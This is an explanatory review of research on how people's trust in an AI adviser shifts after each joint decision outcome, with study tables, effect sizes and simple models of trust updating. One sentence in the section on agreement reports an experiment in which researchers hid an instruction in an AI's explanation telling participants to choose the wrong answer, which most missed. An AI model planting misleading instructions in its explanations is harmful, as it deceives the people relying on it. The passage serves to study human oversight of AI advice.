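# How trust in an AI teammate changes after agreement, disagreement and shared error

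## The possible outcomes of a joint decision, and how trust is measured

Trust in an AI system is a person's belief that the system will help them reach a goal when the result is uncertain. This definition slightly rewords one from Lee and See (2004) that most of the field uses, including the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). A person who works with an AI learns, case by case, whether its answers and their own were right, and each result can change how much they trust the AI next time.

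Researchers have tracked changes in trust since the early 1990s, at first with industrial automation. In a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days and rated their trust in it after every trial. In more recent experiments, an AI suggests an answer to a question, and the person can accept or reject it.

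Calling an AI system a teammate implies more than calling it a decision aid. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, reserve the word "team" for at least one human and one AI agent who work towards a shared goal, have distinct roles and depend on each other. Trust in a teammate also covers more than skill. A common model divides it into beliefs about the other party's ability, its benevolence (whether it acts for one's benefit) and its integrity (whether it keeps to principles one accepts). The National Academies committee adds cooperation, because team members sometimes have to give up a goal of their own for the joint one, which measures of advice-taking don't capture. But most of the evidence bears mainly on trust in the AI's ability, because it comes from a simpler arrangement in which, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance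 to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains, the AI is the adviser and the human is the judge.

### One decision, step by step

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had medical doctors each work through 30 cases with a simulated AI diagnostic aid. Each case gave the patient's age, gender and symptoms, and four possible diagnoses.

Suppose the patient has a cough, a fever and a sharp pain on breathing in. The doctor's initial answer is bronchitis. She then sees the aid's advice for the first time, which is pneumonia with a stated confidence of 80%. She reconsiders and gives pneumonia as her final answer. The feedback screen shows the correct diagnosis and whether she and the aid were right. Last, she rates from 0 to 10 how much she trusts the aid to help her with this task, given all the cases so far. If she answered 6 after the previous case and answers 7 now, her trust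 adjustment is +1.

The doctor has to give an initial answer before seeing the AI's advice, because otherwise nobody can tell what the doctor would have decided alone. This two-step order has become standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that 20 used it.

Yang and colleagues used the same sequence with a simpler task. Their 75 participants viewed 150 pictures for two seconds each. Later, in each of 40 trials, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, and an "image recognition algorithm" then recommended left or right. Participants learned only whether their own final answer was correct, but because there were only two options, they could work out whether the algorithm was correct too.

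### Eight outcome patterns

The initial answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible outcomes.

| Initial answer | AI's advice | Final answer | In plain words | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Both right | Correct agreement |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted correction | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Mistaken override | Wrong override, under-reliance |
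| Right | Wrong | Right | Justified override | Right override |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Misled by the AI | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both wrong | Joint error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Late rescue (rare) | Joint error, right override |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Right answer abandoned (rare) | Wrong override, under-reliance |

An override is any final answer that differs from the AI's advice. Over-reliance means adopting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, so a wrong override is the same as a case of under-reliance. A joint error occurs when the person's initial answer and the AI's advice are both wrong, whatever the person does next.

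Researchers disagree on these labels, especially for the row where everyone is wrong. Raees and Papangelis found three schemes across 22 studies. The oldest, used in 10 studies, considers only the advice and the final answer, so it counts cases where both are wrong as over-reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this groups a doctor whom the AI misled with one who would have made the mistake anyway. Their own scheme, used in another 10 studies, excludes every case in which the initial answer matches the advice. This is a cleaner way to study reliance, but it leaves shared errors without a category. The remaining two studies use a scheme that keeps all eight rows and labels the one where everyone is wrong "detrimental reliance".

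The table's labels also depend on hindsight. Say the aid is right in 90% of cases and the doctor, alone, in 60%. If she can't tell its good advice from its bad, deferring to it is sensible, but under the table's labels this will sometimes count as over-reliance. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), call this way of judging "outcome-graded" and prefer a "strategy-graded" one, based on whether the AI's expected performance was better than the person's. The outcome-graded labels are still useful for studying trust, because people see the outcome before they rate their trust.

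### The rare patterns, and two ways of being wrong together

With only two options, both rare patterns require the doctor to make the odd choice of dropping an answer that the aid has just confirmed. This happens when both were right and she ends up wrong, and also when both were wrong and she ends up right, because they must have picked the same wrong answer. With four options, she and the aid can pick different wrong answers, and she can then end up right by choosing a third. For example, she says bronchitis, the aid says pneumonia, and she settles on the correct diagnosis, a clot in the lung.

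Two of the eight patterns are rare. In the picture experiment, only one of the 75 participants ever produced a late rescue and only five ever abandoned a right answer that the algorithm had confirmed, while at least 63 produced each of the other six patterns. Yang and colleagues left the two rare patterns out of their analysis. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies of medical diagnosis with over 15,000 decisions. After seeing the AI's advice, clinicians changed 7% of all their answers towards it and about 1% in some other way. The second share was larger among radiologists who read knee scans. They changed 6% of their answers, 3% towards the advice and about 3% in some other way.

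The number of options matters more for joint errors. With two options, a joint error is always an agreement, so the doctor gets no warning before the feedback arrives. With four, the doctor and the aid can be wrong in different ways. The simulated aid in Srinivasan and Thomason's diagnosis task drew its wrong answers at random from the three wrong diagnoses, so it would match a mistaken doctor's error only about one time in three. In the other two thirds of joint errors, the two disagree and both are wrong. If the doctor then switches to the aid's answer, this counts as over-reliance even though it makes her no less accurate. A real aid may well share more of its errors with the doctor than a random one does, because the same misleading symptoms can lead both to the same wrong diagnosis.

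### Trust, reliance and self-confidence

Reliance is what a person does with the advice, as opposed to what they believe about the adviser. The two often go together, but either can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is their best option. The doctor may think highly of the aid and still reject "pneumonia" because she knows that this patient has just come off a twelve-hour flight and suspects a clot.

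Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. AI was "terrible at math", but it was the only help available at two in the morning.

Whether people rely on an aid depends partly on their self-confidence, meaning their belief in their own ability at the task. In older automation studies that Yang and colleagues cite, people used the machine when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and worked by hand when the reverse was true. An override can therefore come from low trust in the aid or from high self-confidence, and researchers can't tell which from the override alone. Self-confidence also changes with experience. According to the National Academies, workload affects reliance too. For example, a doctor with a full waiting room may accept advice that she would otherwise have checked.

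Trust and reliance are only loosely linked. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the research on automation and found that the correlation between the two across people was quite low on average. Making the automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised people's dependence on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation for AI advice, r = 0.425, so trust leaves more than 80% of the variation in advice-taking unexplained.

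Trust just before a decision does seem to matter for that decision, though. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study accepted 26% of the aid's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These results need not conflict with the weak correlations, which concern whether trusting people rely on machines more in general, because the study matched each decision with the trust rating immediately before it.

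### Ratings, questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers can tie a change in trust to a particular outcome only if participants rate their trust after every decision. In the picture experiment, participants used a slider that ran from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", and Yang and colleagues converted its position to a 0–100 scale. Each person gave 40 ratings, which yielded 39 trust adjustments because the first rating had no earlier one to compare with.

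A single question about trust can't show which aspect of trust has changed. A fall of five points could mean that the doctor now thinks the aid is incompetent, careless, or only poor at lung cases. Studies also ask different questions. Some ask how likely the AI is to be right on the case at hand, while Srinivasan and Thomason asked how helpful it was on the task in general. A rating given seconds after the word "WRONG" appears may also reflect annoyance as well as belief. Tielman and colleagues point out that constant questionnaires are not viable outside the laboratory.

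Questionnaires at the end of a study ask more. The 12-item scale by Jian and colleagues, probably the best known, includes statements that the system is deceptive, that it is dependable and that its actions will do harm. What a single questionnaire at the end cannot show is which decision moved trust, or when. It may not even agree with the running ratings. Yang and colleagues collected both, from groups whose algorithm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and added an eight-item scale by Muir and Moray. The mean scores were:

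| Algorithm's accuracy | Slider after the last decision | 12-item questionnaire | 8-item questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

All three instruments rank the groups in the same order. But more than two thirds of the slider's total increase occurs between 70% and 80% accuracy, and the questionnaire scores increase mostly between 80% and 90%. Some of this difference could be due to chance, because the study had 75 people in three groups and scores varied widely within each group.

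Different trust questionnaires can also give different results. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* compared the 12-item scale with another established one and found them only weakly related. It also found that trust and distrust are separate factors within the 12-item scale, so a single total can hide the fact that a person finds the aid both dependable and suspicious. A possible compromise is the three-item scale by McGrath and colleagues, described in *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026). Its scores changed when experimenters varied how trustworthy the system was, and they predicted people's intention to rely on it.

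Behaviour needs no questions at all. The crudest measure is how often the final answer matches the advice, and it misleads, because people often agree with the AI before they see what it recommends. In the four medical studies that Campagner and colleagues pooled, clinicians ended up in agreement with the AI 79% of the time, although only 7% of answers had moved towards it. The switch fraction corrects for this by counting disagreements alone:

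switch fraction = disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. A doctor who puts a risk at 10%, sees the aid's estimate of 30% and settles on 15% has a weight of advice of 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25.

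Neither measure shows whether the person was right to change their answer. Schemmer and colleagues therefore calculate the share of cases in which the person accepted the AI's correction when only the AI was right, and the share in which the person kept their own answer when only the person was right. A doctor who always switches to the AI's answer scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

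None of these measures can detect an effect of the advice when the doctor and the aid agree from the start, which happens in every "both right" case and, when there are only two options, in every joint error. Campagner and colleagues learn something from these cases by asking for the person's confidence before and after the advice. If the doctor and the aid both say pneumonia and her confidence rises from 3 to 5 on a six-point scale, the advice has had an effect that wouldn't show up in a count of switches.

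## The measured change in trust after each outcome

In Lee and Moray's 1992 pasteurisation study, participants set two pumps and a heater to automatic or manual control over 60 trials. A pump failed to respond properly on trials 26 and 40. Yang and colleagues, who recount the study, describe a mild rise in trust while the pump worked and a large drop after each fault. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) later found the same sharp decline in people who saw an automated system succeed 20 times and fail once or twice.

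Neither study had enough failures to show whether people keep reacting strongly once failures become common. Yang and colleagues therefore used an aid that failed up to 12 times in 40 trials in their 2021 experiment. Because they had each person's initial answer, they could also sort the changes in trust by outcome pattern.

### The picture-recognition experiment

The 75 participants, whose average age was 23, each made 40 choices between a familiar picture and a new one. A simulated algorithm advised them with a fixed accuracy of 70%, 80% or 90%, so it was wrong 12, 8 or 4 times depending on the group. The experimenters told participants that the algorithm was imperfect but not how often it erred. Participants received a bonus of between one and five dollars, depending on their performance.

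The task was deliberately hard, because if participants had remembered everything, there would have been no data for any pattern that begins with a wrong initial answer. After viewing the pictures, participants spent four minutes writing what they knew about four famous people, and some of the wrong pictures closely resembled the right ones.

The mean trust adjustments for the six common outcomes, in points on the 0–100 trust scale, were:

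| Outcome | Initial answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Participants | Mean trust adjustment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correction | Wrong | Right | Right | 71 | +1.9 | 1.3 |
| Mistaken override | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 72 | +1.6 | 1.7 |
| Both right | Right | Right | Right | 73 | +1.2 | 1.0 |
| Justified override | Right | Wrong | Right | 63 | -3.7 | 4.4 |
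| Both wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 68 | -4.2 | 4.2 |
| Misled by the AI | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 63 | -5.0 | 4.6 |

Trust rose after all three outcomes in which the aid was right and fell after all three in which it was wrong. Each mean change differed from zero (p < .001; chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times). The changes were small, at most five points on a 100-point scale. People varied much more in their reactions to failures than to successes, as the standard deviations show.

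Yang and colleagues then compared pairs of outcomes that differ only in one of the three answers or only in the final answer. The table below gives their planned comparisons. Cohen's d is the size of a difference in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Size of the two changes | t (degrees of freedom) | p | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
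| Both right and justified override | 1.2 and 3.7 | 4.81 (60) | < .001 | 0.62 |
| Mistaken override and both wrong | 1.6 and 4.2 | 5.34 (65) | < .001 | 0.66 |
| Mistaken override and accepted correction | 1.6 and 1.9 | 1.08 (67) | .29 | not given |
| Justified override and misled by the AI | 3.7 and 5.0 | 2.63 (52) | .01 | 0.36 |
| Both right and accepted correction | 1.2 and 1.9 | 4.40 (69) | < .001 | 0.53 |
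| Both wrong and misled by the AI | 4.2 and 5.0 | 1.83 (57) | .07 | 0.24 |

### Failures move trust more than successes

When participants were right both before and after the advice, their trust rose by 1.2 points if the aid was right and fell by 3.7 if it was wrong. For participants who were wrong both times, the gain was 1.6 points and the loss was 4.2. A failure by the aid therefore changed trust about three times as much as a success, even though failures were common in the experiment.

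Pharmacists using a real AI model also lost more trust after its errors than they gained after its correct advice (z = -11.30, p < .001). In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) had 30 licensed pharmacists check whether the pills in photographed bottles matched the prescription. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles with an AI that was right on 82% of them, and rated their trust in it after each bottle.

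A success does not always raise trust. Half of the pharmacists in the 2025 experiment saw a plot of the model's certainty. When the AI correctly rejected a wrongly filled bottle, trust rose among those without the plot and fell among those with it. The plot made trust rise more when the AI approved the right drug and fall more when it approved the wrong one. This last result depends on only two bottles per pharmacist.

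Psychologists call the stronger reaction to failures a negativity bias, but an unbiased learner would show some of it too. Suppose a doctor's opinion of an aid is worth eight remembered cases, of which it got six right, so she expects it to be right 75% of the time. One more success makes seven out of nine, or 78%, a gain of about 3 points. One more failure makes six out of nine, or 67%, a loss of about 8. The failure moves her estimate three times as far because she was expecting a success. In general, for a learner who expects the aid to be right with probability m:

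size of loss ÷ size of gain = m ÷ (1 - m)

In the picture experiment, losses in trust averaged 4.3 points and gains about 1.5, a ratio of 2.9. The formula gives this ratio for someone who expects the aid to be right 74% of the time. The three groups finished with average trust of 57, 74 and 82, so if a trust rating works roughly like an estimate of accuracy, surprise could explain most of the difference in size between losses and gains.

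Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of the aid's reliability on trust adjustments, which counts against this explanation. If it were right, a failure should have lowered trust most in the 90% group, whose members had the most reason to expect success. However, the sample was only big enough to detect a large effect, so the study could have missed a moderate one.

People seem to revise their estimates roughly as the doctor does, but more slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on 30 questions, ten each on grammar, travel planning and the content of pictures. After every question, participants learned the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. The researchers compared each revision with the one prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula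 for learning from evidence, given how firmly the person held their first opinion. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule prescribed (0.52 of the step). This figure combines successes and failures, so it doesn't show whether participants gave failures extra weight.

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) estimated separately how much an AI's errors and correct answers change people's trust in it. The 200 participants saw the AI's confidence in each of 50 answers and guessed whether the answer was right. A model fitted to these guesses estimated each person's learning rate, the share of each surprise that carries over into their general trust in the AI. With an overconfident AI, the rate was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after correct answers. With an underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after correct answers. The two rates were closer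 when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy better.

So people do not always give failures extra weight. They seem to learn most from outcomes that contradict the AI's expressed confidence, such as a confident mistake or a hesitant answer that proves correct. But the participants had no answers of their own to defend and never rated their trust directly. The AI was also right only half the time, so they had less reason to be surprised by its errors than users of an accurate AI would.

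### Outcome bias

Outcome bias means judging the same advice more harshly because the result was bad. Baron and Hershey described it in 1988, using medical decisions and gambles. People rated a decision as worse when it turned out badly, even though the person deciding had the same facts and odds.

Yang and colleagues use two imaginary patients, Mark and Brian, to illustrate how the consequences of a mistake might affect trust. Both have blood in their stools, and a clinical decision system wrongly rates their risk of colon cancer as very low. Mark insists on a colonoscopy anyway, and doctors find and remove polyps in time. Brian can't afford a colonoscopy and soon learns that he has cancer. Brian would probably forgive the system less than Mark would, even though it made the same mistake in both cases.

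In the experiment, Mark's case corresponds to a justified override, and Brian's corresponds more loosely to being misled by the AI. Participants who started with the right answer and kept it despite wrong advice lost 3.7 points of trust. Those who gave up the right answer to follow the advice lost 5.0 points. The difference was significant (p = .01) but fairly small.

Correct advice produced no such effect. Trust rose by 1.9 points when participants accepted the correction and by 1.6 when they rejected it and got the answer wrong, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .29). Yang and colleagues suggest that self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for good results and blame bad ones on outside causes, may have hidden the effect.

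The result for failures could also have other explanations. With only two options, a person who starts out right and receives wrong advice can end up wrong only by following it, so the extra loss of trust may reflect regret at having listened. In Baron and Hershey's experiments, by contrast, people judged decisions they had not made themselves.

Trust before the decision may also affect the measured change. Srinivasan and Thomason found that doctors accepted more wrong advice when their trust was high. The people who followed the aid into an error may therefore have started with higher trust ratings, which had more room to drop. The planned comparison does not adjust for this. An experimenter could separate the explanations by randomly choosing whether the person's answer or the aid's becomes final, so that people with the same trust and the same initial answer get different results.

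### The contrast effect

The contrast effect occurs when something a person has just seen, or sees at the same time, distorts their judgement of something else. In Wexley and colleagues' 1972 study of job interviews, the two previous candidates accounted for up to 12% of the variation in ratings of the next one. Applied to trust, the effect means that people judge the AI's performance against their own on the same question.

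In another imaginary pair of cases, Amy and Marina each have a painful skin lesion, and a decision system correctly says that both have cancer. A doctor has spotted Amy's cancer but missed Marina's. The prediction is that the system will look more impressive in Marina's case because the doctor was wrong.

The picture experiment supports this prediction for successes. Trust rose by 1.9 points when the aid corrected a participant's mistake and by 1.2 when it confirmed a correct answer (p < .001). For failures, the prediction is that an error should reduce trust more when the person's own answer was right. Trust fell by 5.0 points when the aid led participants to abandon a right answer and by 4.2 when their first answer was already wrong, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = .07).

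A second pharmacy experiment found nearly the reverse. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) gave 50 pharmacists the same kind of checking task and an AI that was right about 79% of the time. In one part of the experiment, pharmacists judged each bottle alone, and the AI intervened only if it disagreed. Trust ratings moved further, up or down, after an intervention than when there was none. When the AI wrongly judged a correctly filled bottle to be a mismatch, it mistakenly challenged pharmacists who had rightly accepted the bottle. It did not intervene if they had wrongly rejected it, and they learned from the feedback that both had been wrong. Trust fell 7.3 points further after the mistaken challenge than after the shared error (p = .009), although the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 to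 14 points. The same difference was marginal in the picture task.

The challenge also interrupted the pharmacist's work and required a second look, which could have lowered trust by itself. The change in trust did not differ significantly between challenge and agreement after the AI's other kind of error, approving a wrongly filled bottle. It also did not differ significantly after correct predictions, where a contrast effect should have made a useful correction raise trust more than agreement. Only five bottles in each block involved a wrongly approved drug, and skilled pharmacists may have needed few corrections, so some of these comparisons were probably based on little data.

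An ordinary assessment of the AI's usefulness would produce the same pattern as the contrast effect. If trust means believing that the AI will help, an AI that catches a mistake has given better evidence of this than one that agrees with a correct answer. Similarly, an AI that turns a right answer into a wrong one has done harm that a joint error has not. Yang and colleagues treat both outcome bias and the contrast effect as departures from rational judgement, but their data can't separate the contrast effect from a sensible response to how much the AI helped.

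When the person and the aid are both wrong, outcome bias implies a larger loss of trust than after a justified override, because the final answer is wrong. But the contrast effect implies a smaller loss, because the person did no better than the aid. The measured losses were 4.2 and 3.7 points, but the researchers did not plan or report a test of this difference.

### Outcomes that nobody assigned

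The experimenters controlled how often the aid was right, but the outcome of each trial also depended on the participant's memory and choices. People who remembered fewer pictures made more joint errors with the aid, and people who deferred to it more were misled more often. People whose initial answer was wrong had probably also felt less sure of it, which might make the aid's mistake easier to forgive.

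The comparisons remove part of this problem by setting each participant's average for one outcome against their own average for another. This largely cancels out stable differences between people, such as a habit of using the whole slider. But it excludes anyone who never produced one of the two outcomes, so the test of outcome bias for failures covers 53 of the 75 participants. The comparisons also don't remove differences between trials, since the same person may be confident on one and guessing on the next.

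Each person in the 90% group, which had the best aid, also saw only four failures, spread over three outcomes, so an individual's average is often based on one or two reactions. This probably contributes to the large standard deviations for failures. Yang and colleagues used a stricter significance threshold to account for multiple tests when comparing successes with failures, but report no such correction for the other four tests. If the usual threshold of .05 were divided by four, to .0125, the outcome-bias result would only just meet it.

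The experiment gives no averages for the two rare outcomes, late rescues and abandoned right answers. Yang and colleagues propose experiments that deliberately produce these outcomes. They also acknowledge that a single slider may miss some dimensions of trust.

No later experiment considered here reports the same six averages. The pharmacy studies sort changes mainly by what the AI did, and only the second distinguishes agreement from disagreement. Srinivasan and Thomason collected the necessary data but used it to predict trust levels from past outcomes, with moderate success, and did not publish the mean change after each outcome. The finding that failures change trust more than successes do therefore has good support, but the ranking of outcomes within each group depends largely on one memory task with 75 people.

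### From single changes to final trust

The averages make it possible to estimate how reliable an aid must be to keep the trust it has. If a success adds about 1.5 points, a failure removes about 4.3, and the aid is right with probability p, the average change per decision is:

1.5p - 4.3(1 - p)

This equals zero when p = 4.3 ÷ 5.8, or about 0.74. Trust would hold steady in an aid that is right about 74% of the time and slowly fall in a less reliable one.

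The break-even point also depends on the user. Someone who is always right at first and never defers to the aid gains 1.2 points per success and loses 3.7 per failure, so the aid must be right about 76% of the time. Someone who is always wrong at first and always defers gains 1.9 and loses 4.2, so the aid must be right 69% of the time. If the same person never defers, the gain drops to 1.6 and the aid must be right about 72% of the time. The required accuracy is highest, at 81%, for someone who is always right at first but always defers, because this person gains 1.2 and loses 5.0.

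Other evidence roughly supports a threshold in this region. Dalhousie University's *most people dont trust automation*, a blog post on research in one of its laboratories, reports that trust keeps declining when automation is less than 70% reliable and can hold above that level. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people watched a robot stow items and could adjust a trust slider at any time. When they moved it, trust fell by an average of 14.7 points for a robot that misplaced half of the items and rose by an average of 16.3 for one that made no mistakes. If successes and failures affected trust equally, the first average should have been close to zero, unless people had started with high expectations.

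Adding up the average changes predicts final trust less well. The table below adds 39 average changes to a starting rating of 65, chosen only for illustration, and compares the result with the ratings Yang and colleagues report after the last trial.

| Aid's reliability | Average change per decision | Total over 39 changes | Predicted final trust | Reported final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | -0.24 | -9 | 56 | 56.6 |
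| 80% | +0.34 | +13 | 78 | 73.8 |
| 90% | +0.92 | +36 | 101 | 81.6 |

The prediction for the 90% group is impossible because the scale stops at 100. Changing the shared starting point would not make the predictions fit, because addition would still give a gap of about 23 points between the 80% and 90% groups, and the reported gap is 7.8. To fit, all three groups would have to start at different levels, with the 90% group the least trusting at about 46. But before the experiment, the groups had scored almost the same on a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust machines.

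Part of the overshoot comes from using 1.5 points per success, an average that weights the three kinds of success equally. If the person and the AI were both right in most successes, the average gain would be closer to 1.2. Even at 1.2 points per success, the 90% group would finish with trust at about 90.

The scale's upper limit explains some of the rest. A participant who already rates their trust at 98 out of 100 can raise it by at most two points, however often the aid succeeds. Participants with a very reliable aid get close to the limit soonest.

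Changes in trust should also shrink with experience. The doctor with eight remembered cases lost about 8 points after one failure and gained about 3 after one success. After 40 more cases with the same success rate, she has 36 successes out of 48. A further success now raises her estimate by only 0.5 points and a failure lowers it by 1.5, so a failure still has three times the effect of a success. Yang and colleagues cite a consistent finding from other work by Yang, that an average person's trust stabilised over repeated use of the same automation. An average taken over the whole session would hide such shrinkage.

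The final rating was also related to people's general attitudes toward machines. In the picture experiment, people who scored ten points higher on the questionnaire about trusting machines gave final ratings about 4.5 points higher, after controlling for the aid's reliability. The questionnaire score did not predict how much people adjusted their trust, which suggests that they started with different levels of trust but reacted to outcomes in much the same way.

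In some experiments, trust hardly followed the aid's record. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave people an aid for identifying colours. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. If each success had raised trust by a fixed amount and each error had lowered it by a fixed amount, the second group would have trusted the aid much more by the middle of the task. The researchers found no difference in trust between the groups at any stage, although people's use of the aid did follow its reliability.

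How trust changes also depends on the particular cases. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly with nurses, trust declined over one series of cases and stayed fairly stable over another. Participants gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings even though they rated each one before learning whether it was right. Some of the advice evidently looked implausible to them, so they lost some trust before getting the feedback.

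## When the AI is right: agreement, accepted correction and mistaken override

In the picture experiment, trust rose by 1.2 points when the person and the AI were both right, by 1.9 after the person accepted the AI's correction, and by 1.6 after the person mistakenly overrode the AI. All three gains are small, probably for different reasons.

### When both are right

Suppose the doctor diagnoses pneumonia, the aid agrees, and both are right. She would have got the case right without the aid, so if she judges the aid by how much it helps her, she has little reason to raise her rating of it.

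She also learns little about the aid's skill from an easy case. Say she thinks the aid is equally likely to be good or mediocre. On easy cases, a good aid is right 95% of the time and a mediocre one 90%. On hard cases, the figures are 80% and 50%. After one success on an easy case, she should put the chance that the aid is good at 95 ÷ (95 + 90), or 51%. After one success on a hard case, she should put it at 80 ÷ (80 + 50), or 62%. People get easy cases right more often than hard ones, so the successes they share with an AI will tend to be on easy cases, which are less informative.

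Trust also has less room to grow if it starts high, as it did among the students who discussed reasoning questions with a chat assistant in an experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed their own experiment with grammar, travel and picture questions, and found that participants left their estimate of the AI's accuracy unchanged 67.3% of the time. Participants changed their estimates less often when they already thought highly of the AI, and less often after a success than after an equally surprising error.

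So an average gain of 1.2 points doesn't necessarily mean that a typical success adds about a point. If two thirds of the ratings in the picture experiment also stayed the same, the others would have had to rise by 3.6 points on average. Some people who left their rating unchanged may still have changed their opinion slightly, because not everyone bothers to move a slider by a point or two.

People also seem to look less closely at advice that agrees with them. In an online study by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. They took about half as long over the final answer when the AI agreed with them. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the AI's explanation telling participants to pick the wrong option.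 The AI agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, and 87% of participants missed the instruction.

### When the person accepts the AI's correction

Now suppose the doctor first says bronchitis, then correctly switches to the aid's diagnosis of pneumonia. The aid helped her this time, and the contrast effect may make it look better to her. Her initial mistake also suggests that the case was hard, which makes the aid's success better evidence of skill.

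This last explanation doesn't depend on whether she takes the advice, so it predicts that trust should also rise more after a mistaken override than after agreement, since her first answer was wrong in that case too. The average rises fit this prediction (1.6 points after a mistaken override and 1.2 after agreement), but Yang and colleagues did not test the difference.

A correction can only help if the person accepts it, and people often don't. When the AI disagreed with a participant in the drop-out study, the participant switched to its answer 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues also split the results by whether participants had prior experience with AI:

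| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% |
| With AI experience | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Without AI experience | 51.0% | 40.2% |
| With AI experience, given text explanations | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Without AI experience, given text explanations | 76.7% | 73.3% |

Participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still turned down about half of the corrections. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so participants would have done about as well by copying it every time.

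Experienced participants accepted 8 percentage points less of the wrong advice than inexperienced participants did, and 4 points less of the right advice, so they differed mainly in being harder to mislead. Text explanations persuaded inexperienced participants about three quarters of the time, whether or not the AI was right. The comparison between explanation types is weak because the researchers tested text in a later round, with a different AI model from the one they used for the group without explanations. They also compared experience levels within right and wrong advice without statistical tests.

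Switching answers shows reliance rather than trust, and it may also depend on how attached people are to their own answer. Participants who spent longer on their first answer switched less often. The study can't show how a successful correction changes trust, because participants did not learn after each case who had been right.

### Accepting advice after an unexpected failure

A person may also accept a correction because they have just lost confidence in their own reasoning. Di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026), in *Sensemaking and AI*, tested this in three studies with number puzzles.

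Participants in the first study completed four number puzzles. In the first two, the numbers kept rising, and participants learned that their answers were correct. The third puzzle worked the same way, but the researchers told half the participants that their answer was wrong, whatever they had written. On the fourth puzzle, some participants could see a suggestion from an AI that had supposedly been 70% accurate in earlier tests. It proposed 4, 12, 40, 28, 36, which has a possible explanation but breaks the rule that the numbers always rise.

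The analysis covered 93 people who saw this suggestion. Those who had just been told they were wrong had three times the odds of accepting it, although the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.1 to 8.1. Those told they were right had 5.5 times the odds of rejecting it without seriously trying to understand it. Overall, 29% accepted the suggestion, but only three people could explain the pattern. The others accepted it even though the researchers had said that an unexplained answer would earn only half the bonus. The analysis left out another 39 people who chose not to look at the suggestion, so the result applies only to people who were willing to look.

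In the second study, 50 students solved the same puzzles while thinking aloud. Those told they had failed the third puzzle spent an average of 106 seconds trying to explain the AI's suggestion, compared with 41 seconds for the others. Eleven students accepted the suggestion. Seven of them spent all their remaining time trying to justify it and never looked for a solution of their own. One said they "became obsessed with finding the pattern by looking at the solution".

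The third study tested what happens when the suggestion is wrong. All 163 participants received the false bad news about the third puzzle, and the researchers then varied the AI's suggestion on the fourth:

| AI's suggestion | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 89.7% |
| Followed the familiar rule | 90% |
| Broke the familiar rule but had a valid explanation | 100% |
| Had no valid explanation | 65% |

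A nonsensical suggestion therefore lowered participants' accuracy by about 25 percentage points. It is unclear how much of this loss came from their shaken confidence, because the study had no comparison group that was told its third answer was right.

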